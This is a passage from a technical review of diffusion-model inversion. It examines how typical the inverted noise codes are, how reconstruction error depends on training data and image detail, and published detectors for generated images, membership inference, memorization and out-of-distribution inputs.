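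*Taming Diffusion for Dataset Distillation with High Representativeness* (2025) makes the more optimistic claim that, with enough steps, a Gaussian can approximate the codes of images from one class. It treats the entries of these codes as independent, but the correlations that remain at 1,000 steps are evidence against this, at least for the three models above. The paper also fits a separate mean and variance to each entry, so the claim could hold for a class even if its codes looked quite unlike standard Gaussian noise.

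### Replacing the first steps with random noise

If the trouble starts in the first steps, one remedy is to leave them out. *There and Back Again* adds random noise to the image with the ordinary noising formula and begins inversion from there, much like the singularity skipping described earlier. With 50 steps in total, replacing the first two had these effects:

| Model | Inversion | Correlation in codes | Mean absolute reconstruction error | SSIM |
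|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFloyd IF | all 50 steps | 0.643 | 0.073 | 0.878 |
| DeepFloyd IF | first 2 replaced | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.845 |
| DiT | all 50 steps | 0.159 | 0.052 | 0.839 |
| DiT | first 2 replaced | 0.036 | 0.085 | 0.658 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | all 50 steps | 0.166 | 0.027 | 0.814 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | first 2 replaced | 0.120 | 0.035 | 0.716 |

The correlations fell to about the level of pure noise, which scored 0.049, 0.037 and 0.115 on the three models in this test. The paper describes the cost to reconstruction as minor. This is fair for DeepFloyd IF, but DiT lost a good deal of local structure. (The paper's main results give a smaller rise in DiT's error, to 0.07.)

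With 1,000 steps, replacing a single step removed most of the excess correlation for the 64×64 ADM and DeepFloyd IF. ADM's reconstruction error did not change, and DeepFloyd IF's fell from 0.044 to 0.024.

The paper also reports an interpolation test on 20,000 generated images, which were inverted so that random pairs of codes could be mixed. Mixtures of the original starting noise gave equally good images all along the arc, while mixtures of the inverted codes gave worse and less varied images towards the middle. Replacing the first two steps largely solved this problem too. Min and colleagues report a similar improvement for bedroom photographs, with image quality close to that of sampling from fresh noise.

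However, the new codes look typical because the method adds typical noise to the image. Different random draws give the same photograph different codes, none of which is necessarily the true starting noise. Skipping also makes the reconstruction depend more on the training data, as the earlier Gaussian example showed, so a method may give an unfamiliar image a typical-looking code by losing some of what made the image unfamiliar.

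A method that reconstructs images more accurately can also produce less typical codes. In a comparison on 2,000 images from Stable Diffusion XL, plain DDIM inversion had the highest PSNR, 27.6 dB, but also the most correlated codes, at 0.16. Running DPM-solvers in reverse lowered the correlation to 0.09, close to the 0.08 for noise, but the PSNR fell to 22.6–24.8 dB.

### Recovering the true starting noise

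Zeng and colleagues compare five inversion methods on three pixel-space models, again using images that each model had generated. They use 50 sampling steps and no prompts, and report three mean squared errors:

- **Code error** compares the recovered code with the true starting noise. An array of zeros would score about 1, and an unrelated Gaussian code about 2.
- **Reconstruction error** compares the original image with the one sampled from the recovered code.
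- **Self-interpolation error** compares the original image with one sampled from the point halfway along the arc between the true noise and the recovered code.

| Images | Method | Code error | Reconstruction error | Self-interpolation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | DDIM inversion | 0.795 | 0.029 | 0.450 |
| CelebA faces | AIDI | 0.879 | 0.000019 | 1.304 |
| CelebA faces | hybrid | 0.239 | 0.000018 | 0.139 |
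| Bedrooms | DDIM inversion | 0.600 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| Bedrooms | AIDI | 0.151 | 0.00012 | 0.118 |
| Bedrooms | hybrid | 0.092 | 0.000095 | 0.061 |
| Churches | DDIM inversion | 0.708 | 0.031 | 0.401 |
| Churches | AIDI | 0.380 | 0.00018 | 0.335 |
| Churches | hybrid | 0.244 | 0.00019 | 0.182 |

The other two methods, ReNoise and pix2pix-zero, add a penalty that pushes the predicted noise towards Gaussian statistics. The penalty made little difference. ReNoise's code and self-interpolation errors were almost identical to AIDI's, and pix2pix-zero's were close to DDIM inversion's.

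Zeng and colleagues conclude that fixed-point methods such as AIDI reconstruct images better than DDIM inversion but are worse at recovering the starting noise and at interpolation. Their results support this only for faces, since AIDI did better on all three measures for bedrooms and churches.

The pixels in the face images presumably run from −1 to 1, since an error of 1.304 would be impossible if they ran from 0 to 1. On that scale, AIDI's reconstructions were off by only about half a brightness level. The true noise and the recovered code therefore gave practically the same portrait, but the point halfway between them gave a badly corrupted one.

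The real sampler's response to codes between these two is evidently far from linear. In the Gaussian model, where the sampler is linear, the halfway point would give the same portrait with about 13% more contrast if both codes had typical norms, and the error would be a few hundredths at most. The codes from AIDI and ReNoise also contained visible traces of the portrait, such as the outline of the head.

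Zeng and colleagues developed the hybrid method, which uses 1,000 rounds of gradient descent in the first step to search for a slightly noisy array that sampling would turn into the given image. It uses fixed-point iteration for the remaining steps. Zeng and colleagues found that gradient descent worked poorly on later steps and do not know why. The improvement in the code error fits the other evidence that the first step matters most. Each run takes 76 seconds, compared with 1.5 for DDIM inversion.

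### Sketches and degraded photographs

In *Accelerating Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems through Shortcut Sampling*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2023) inverted 100 ImageNet photographs at their original resolution and at resolutions reduced by factors of 2, 4 and 8. The lower the resolution, the further the network's noise predictions departed from a standard normal distribution during inversion. The noise code is a weighted sum of the original image and these predictions, so distorted predictions lead to a distorted code.

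In *Training-Free Sketch-Guided Diffusion with Latent Optimization*, Ding, Mao and Aizawa (2024) inverted 100 photographs and 200 sketches with Stable Diffusion, using 50 steps each. The photographs' codes stayed close to standard Gaussian noise. The sketches' codes had a similar mean but a much lower variance. When they sampled from a sketch's code with a prompt asking for a photo, the result still looked like a sketch.

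Bourriez, Vérine and Genovesio (2026) found a similar result with different models in *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion*. They inverted low-resolution microscope images and line drawings of shoes to turn them into detailed images. The codes lacked fine-scale variation and kept a coarse imprint of the input. Across 2,000 codes, most of the variance lay in a few components, and the effect was stronger at lower resolutions. Sampling from these codes gave overly smooth images.

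Bourriez and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective, whereas *There and Back Again* attributes it to the first inversion steps. Bourriez and colleagues found that networks trained to predict the clean image instead of the noise did not have the problem, but generated images that followed the input's structure less closely. The two explanations are compatible, since the choice of objective could well affect how the network behaves near zero noise.

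These results don't show that the codes were atypical because the images were unfamiliar. Sketches and small, blurry photographs are common on the web, so they are hardly out-of-distribution for Stable Diffusion. Bourriez and colleagues conditioned their model on the kind of input being inverted, so its training data presumably included such images. The inputs do, however, all lack fine detail.

In the Gaussian model, reducing an image's resolution by a factor of 8 in each direction is alone enough to produce a code with low variance, even if the inversion is exact. The code is close to zero along all but about 1 in 64 components. If the remaining components are typical, the norm falls to an eighth of its usual value, from 443 to about 55 for a 256×256 colour image.

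An ideal network trained only on sharp photographs would therefore correctly give a blurred photograph an atypical code. In practice, however, inversion error also reduces the variance in the flat parts of familiar images.

### Whether an atypical code means an unfamiliar image

When images generated by the 64×64 ADM are inverted with the same model in 100 steps, their codes have an average correlation of 0.13, more than three times the value for fresh noise. Another image whose code has this correlation would therefore not be unusual for the model. With DeepFloyd IF, even a correlation of 0.5 would be ordinary. The number of steps also matters, since the ADM's own images reach 0.42 when inverted in 10 steps.

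The norm test can also make the opposite mistake and miss an unusual image. An image could match the training data except along one component, where it lies 20 standard deviations from the mean. Fewer than one training image in $10^{88}$ would lie that far out. Yet in a 256×256 colour image, this raises the squared norm of the code by only about 400, which is less than the standard deviation of 627 for the squared norm of random codes.

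Codes should therefore be compared with those of ordinary images inverted with the same model, prompt settings and number of steps, not with ideal noise. Ding and colleagues included photographs for this purpose, and Liu and colleagues compared the codes of the same photographs before and after degradation. Neither comparison controls for the amount of flat area or fine detail. Doing so would mean comparing a sketch on white paper with, say, a photograph of a bird against a clear sky.

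Shuffling the church image described earlier added sharp edges, and the shuffled image's code was slightly longer than the original's. The sketches, which contain less detail, had codes with too little variance. This is only one shuffled image, but it suggests that these simple statistics may reflect how much fine detail a picture contains more than how unfamiliar it is. Testing this would require familiar and unfamiliar images with the same amount of detail, such as dog faces and galaxies matched for the proportion of flat area.

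## Whether reconstruction error depends on the training data

Reconstruction error, like the noise code, may reflect a picture's detail as much as its unfamiliarity. Yet several methods use this error, or a closely related measure, to tell generated images from photographs, or training images from ones the model has never seen. These methods could not work if every image had the same error, so they challenge premise 3, that accuracy depends little on whether an image is familiar.

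Many of these methods report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the method ranks a random image from one group above a random image from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a high value can show that the error differs between groups but not that the difference is large. For example, if every photograph had an error of 8.1 brightness levels and every generated image an error of 8.0, the AUROC would be 1, though no viewer could see the difference.

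### Why some paths leave larger errors

In the rescaled variables, the network's estimate of the clean image is $\hat x_0=\bar x-\sigma\,\epsilon_\theta$. The slope of the exact path is $\epsilon_\theta$, so differentiating along the path gives

$$\frac{d\epsilon_\theta}{d\sigma}=-\frac1\sigma\,\frac{d\hat x_0}{d\sigma}.$$

One step up and back down leaves a residue of about $-h^2\,d\epsilon_\theta/d\sigma$, which therefore equals

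$$\frac{h^2}{\sigma}\,\frac{d\hat x_0}{d\sigma}.$$

The error depends on how fast the network's estimate of the clean image changes with the noise level.

Training can make the network's estimate of the image change less between noise levels, for instance when the network has learned a particular picture so well that it recovers the same details at many of them. A lack of detail in the image can have the same effect. The estimate of a clear sky may hardly change as the noise falls, while the estimate of a brick wall keeps gaining detail. A low reconstruction error could therefore come from either training or simple image content.

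### Generated images and photographs

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, inverted and reconstructed pictures of bedrooms with a pixel-space model trained on bedroom photographs, using 20 DDIM steps in each direction. They then trained a classifier to detect generated images from maps of the absolute error at each pixel. On test pictures from eight diffusion models, the classifier's average accuracy was 99.9%.

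They argued that a model can reconstruct generated images well because these come from the distribution it samples from, whereas the reconstruction of a photograph drifts into that distribution. The exact flow would return both kinds of image perfectly, so any such difference must come from numerical error. Their explanation also does not fit well with the classifier's 99.9% accuracy on bedroom images from StyleGAN, which is not a diffusion model.

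*AEROBLADE* (2024) found a simpler cause. The published error maps of real photographs were JPEG files, which lose some detail in compression, while those of generated images were lossless PNG files. The paper retested the published classifier after changing only the file format:

| Error maps in the test | Format of maps labelled real | Format of maps labelled generated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
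| Real and generated bedrooms | JPEG | PNG | 100% |
| Real and generated bedrooms | JPEG | JPEG | 50.1% |
| Generated bedrooms only, half labelled real | PNG | PNG | 50.0% |
| Generated bedrooms only, half labelled real | JPEG | PNG | 99.9% |

The classifier had learned to recognise JPEG compression. Generated images may still have slightly smaller errors than photographs, but these accuracy figures don't show this. A fair test would retrain the classifier on error maps in one format. *AEROBLADE* also suggests giving the generated images the same JPEG compression as the photographs before computing any errors.

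*AEROBLADE* proposes a detector that doesn't use inversion or sampling. It passes an image through the autoencoders of three latent diffusion models and takes the smallest reconstruction error, measured with only the second layer of the LPIPS network. The test compared 1,000 photographs with 1,000 images from each of seven generators. Average precision was between 0.978 and 0.999, where guessing would give about 0.5.

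When mean squared error replaced LPIPS, average precision fell to 0.53 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.57 for version 1.5, barely better than guessing. It was between 0.79 and 0.89 for the other five generators. So a detector can be almost perfect even when the two groups have nearly indistinguishable PSNRs, because the difference it uses is in fine texture and adds little to the total error.

The photographs probably had larger errors than the generated images because generated images come out of a decoder and so lie within the range of images it can produce. For at least 99.5% of the images from each generator, the autoencoder with the smallest error was the generator's own or, for Midjourney, whose autoencoder is not public, that of Stable Diffusion 2. Familiar subjects have little to do with the difference, since the photographs came from LAION, the web image collection used to train Stable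 Diffusion, and the prompts for the four open models were derived from those photographs.

*AEROBLADE* also tried adding inversion and sampling inside the latent space. One or two steps, out of a possible 50, made almost no difference, and more steps made detection notably worse. One explanation, from *LaRE²* (2024), is that errors accumulate over full inversion and sampling, so it is hard to tell whether a poor reconstruction is due to the kind of image or to the procedure. The *LaRE²* detector measures the error of a single denoising step. *FIRE* (2024) looks for frequency bands that are hard to reconstruct.

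### Training images and held-out images

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a particular image was in a model's training set. In *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?*, Duan, Kong and colleagues (2023) randomly split each of four datasets in half and trained a pixel-space model on one half. Both halves contain the same kinds of pictures, so unfamiliar subjects or different amounts of detail cannot explain a consistent difference between them.

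Their method, SecMI, looks at a single step:

1. Invert the image deterministically to noise level 100 of 1,000.
2. Take one more step up and one step back down.
3. Measure the squared distance between the arrays before and after step 2.

With $h$ as the step size in $\sigma$, this distance equals

$$\bar\alpha_t\,h^2\,\bigl\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_{t+1},t+1)\bigr\rVert^2 ,$$

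where $t+1$ means the next level in use. Apart from the factor $\bar\alpha_t$, it is the squared size of the residue that one step contributes to a DDIM round trip. SecMI therefore tests directly whether training affects numerical inversion error.

Reconstruction error does depend on the training data. Held-out images generally had larger errors than training images, and the gap widened towards the clean end of the path. Thresholding the error separated the two groups with an average AUC of 0.881 across the four datasets. A classifier trained on maps of the step error raised this to 0.949.

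The two groups still overlap considerably. When the threshold wrongly flagged 1% of held-out images as training images, it correctly identified 9% to 13% of the actual training images. The classifier identified 27% to 38%. For most images, the step error therefore does not show whether the model trained on them.

Duan and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. They prove that their step error approaches the usual noise-prediction error as the network's predictions become perfect. But both errors are zero in that limit, so the proof doesn't establish how closely they agree in a real network. The formula for the residue suggests that the difference may also arise because the estimate of the clean image changes less along the path of a training image.

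The effect appears even when generated images are only slightly closer to the training images than to held-out ones. On CIFAR-10, the FID between 25,000 generated images and the training half was 9.66, compared with 9.85 for the held-out half. Training without the usual random mirroring of images raised SecMI's AUC above 0.9, as one would expect if overfitting contributes to the signal.

SecMI's performance also depends on the prompt. On Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on COCO photographs, its AUC was 0.875 with the original captions and 0.720 with empty prompts. On the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, it was about 0.70. This last test compared training images from LAION with held-out images from COCO, so some of the measured separation may reflect differences between the two datasets rather than whether the model was trained on the images. Duan and colleagues criticise this kind of design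 in another group's work because it makes membership inference much easier.

Later work still uses such errors. *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (2025) treats SecMI, PIA and a simple comparison of training losses as versions of one scheme. PIA calculates a starting noise array for each image to avoid the variation caused by random noise.

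### Memorized and ordinary training images

Diffusion models can memorize some of their training images, reproducing them almost exactly from many different random codes, but most training images never appear in their output. *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures memorization from the codes instead of the reconstruction error.

DDIM inversion finds one code for an image. Their measure, InvMM, searches for a whole Gaussian distribution of codes that all generate the image. If the $i$-th entry of these codes has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of this distribution from standard Gaussian noise:

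$$\frac12\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2+s_i^2-\ln s_i^2-1\right).$$

A score of zero would mean that ordinary random codes always produce the image. As the distribution shrinks to a single code, every $s_i$ approaches zero and the score approaches infinity. The fact that an invertible sampler has a code for every image therefore does not affect the score.

Both groups in the main comparisons consist of training images. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, Ma and colleagues compared 76 images that other researchers had shown to be heavily memorized with 50 random images from LAION, and obtained an AUC of 0.994. For a CIFAR-10 model, they compared 99 training images that had appeared among a million random samples with 1,000 other training images. The AUC was 0.997, and the measure detected 90% of the memorized images at a 1% false positive rate. The ordinary training loss had an AUC of 0.981 but detected only 41%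 at that rate.

Repeating images in the training data strongly affected whether the model reproduced them. A latent model trained on 2,500 portraits reproduced none of the 250 portraits under study in 10,000 random samples. When the training set contained each of those 250 portraits ten times, 237 of them appeared.

For more than half of the CIFAR-10 images, the search found no suitable distribution, even when it ignored how far the codes were from Gaussian noise. Ma and colleagues call these images "not invertible" and suggest that the small network lacked the capacity to memorize every training image. This result is consistent with the one-to-one flow because their search looks for noise that the network predicts correctly when mixed with the image at every noise level, which means looking for a nearly straight path. DDIM inversion can also follow a curved path.

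Some held-out portraits also scored better on the memorization measure than some training portraits, and the model could regenerate such held-out images almost identically. The training portraits came from FFHQ and the held-out ones from CelebA-HQ, so differences between the datasets may explain part of the overlap in scores.

### Differences along the inversion path

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) introduces DiffPath, which uses an image's whole path to the noise code and never reconstructs the image. DiffPath inverts each image in ten DDIM steps, records the noise predictions, and summarises them and their changes between steps in six numbers. It then scores the image under a distribution fitted to these numbers for a set of reference images, so an image whose path is unusual for that set counts as out-of-distribution.

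The table gives the AUROC for three of the twelve comparisons and the average over all twelve. Each comparison lists the reference set first. SVHN is the collection of house numbers.

| Model trained on | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA faces | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.939 | 0.484 | 0.961 | 0.853 |
| SVHN | 0.742 | 0.482 | 0.991 | 0.838 |
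| CelebA | 0.910 | 0.897 | 0.939 | 0.931 |
| ImageNet | 0.856 | 0.502 | 0.943 | 0.850 |
| nothing (random weights) | 0.338 | 0.426 | 0.665 | 0.501 |

Training clearly affects the path, since the untrained network did no better than guessing on average. But DiffPath can separate two groups of images even when the model was trained on neither. The ImageNet model did about as well overall as the CIFAR-10 model, which could not distinguish its own training domain from faces. So DiffPath mainly detects that two groups have different paths, and the reference images determine which group counts as familiar.

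A simpler version of DiffPath is closer to reconstruction error. It adds up the squared changes between neighbouring noise predictions, the same changes that produce the residues in a DDIM round trip. With the ImageNet model, this sum separated CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.965. The two collections should therefore have different reconstruction errors after a ten-step round trip, although the score does not show which errors would be larger.

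The same number could not distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from their colour negatives, with an AUROC of exactly 0.500. Negatives are rare among ordinary photographs, yet their paths bend as much as those of the originals. Heng and colleagues explain that reversing the sign of every pixel should only reverse the signs along the path. The six-number version retains the signs and separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994.

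Image preparation can produce false differences here too. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images to fit the model while shrinking CelebA images blurs only the CIFAR-10 images. This raised the AUROC for distinguishing the two datasets to 0.998, compared with 0.807 when both had the same blur. Heng and colleagues corrected for this in their main results.

DiffPath has also worked on scientific data. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) trained new diffusion models on its own datasets to test DiffPath, which scored slightly higher than the paper's own method. The paper objects that DiffPath relies on a model happening to produce different paths for unfamiliar inputs, whereas its own method trains the model to do so.

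### When simple unfamiliar images do better

Heng and colleagues also tested DDPM-OOD, an earlier detector that adds random noise to an image, denoises it and measures how closely the result matches the original. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers was 0.390. This means that the unfamiliar house number was reconstructed better than the CIFAR-10 image in 61% of comparisons. With a model trained on house numbers, the house number was reconstructed better in 95% of comparisons.

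Training therefore made a considerable difference, but not enough to reverse the order. House numbers are mostly plain digits on plain backgrounds, while CIFAR-10 photographs contain more varied detail. Similarly, a model trained on faces reconstructed faces better than CIFAR-10 photographs in 80% of comparisons, but better than house numbers in only 64%.

These figures come from denoising images after adding random noise, not from deterministic round trips. Similarity to the training data should matter more here than after inversion, because the model has to replace the detail that the noise destroys. Yet the dog-face model had its lowest error on galaxies against mostly dark sky, which is consistent with an image's simplicity outweighing its similarity to the training data. If simplicity can matter more here, it could easily do so in a DDIM round trip.

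The autoencoder errors in *AEROBLADE* also depend on content. In photographs, small patches had higher errors the more complex they were, as measured by JPEG file size. This trend was much weaker in generated images, and the difference in error between real and generated patches was greatest for complex patches. Comparing real and generated images of different complexity could therefore hide the effect of their origin.

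### Small errors and differences between errors

For small steps of size $h$ on a smooth path, the round-trip error of an image $x$ is roughly

$$e(x,h)\approx C_\theta(x)\,h ,$$

where the coefficient $C_\theta(x)$ depends on the image and on the trained network. Invertibility and smooth predictions explain why the error approaches zero for every image as the steps shrink. Training and image content affect the coefficient, and so determine how small the error is at a given number of steps.

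The ratio between two images' errors does not depend on $h$ in this approximation. Suppose a familiar image has an error of 12 brightness levels at 50 steps, and an unfamiliar one has an error of 13.2, which is 10% larger. With 20 times as many steps, the errors would be 0.6 and 0.66 levels. Both reconstructions would be near-perfect, but a detector with access to unrounded values could still tell them apart.

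In the results from earlier sections, familiarity affected error less than the choice of subject or the number of steps did, although the comparison is rough because the models and measures differ. The dog-face model's average errors on unfamiliar domains were within about 8% of its error on dogs. With Stable Diffusion, the root-mean-square error was about 1.8 times as large for Van Gogh paintings as for parachutes, though both are familiar subjects. On CIFAR-10, using 10 DDIM steps instead of 100 made the error about four times as large.

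The detectors therefore show that training affects the error, but this is compatible with premise 3 if the premise means that the effect is small. The size of the effect is less certain for very unfamiliar images, because the theorem does not require $C_\theta(x)$ to be small. The clearest test would use the same images with two models, one trained on dogs and one on galaxies, at both 50 and 1,000 steps. This would vary how familiar each image is to the model while keeping its content fixed.
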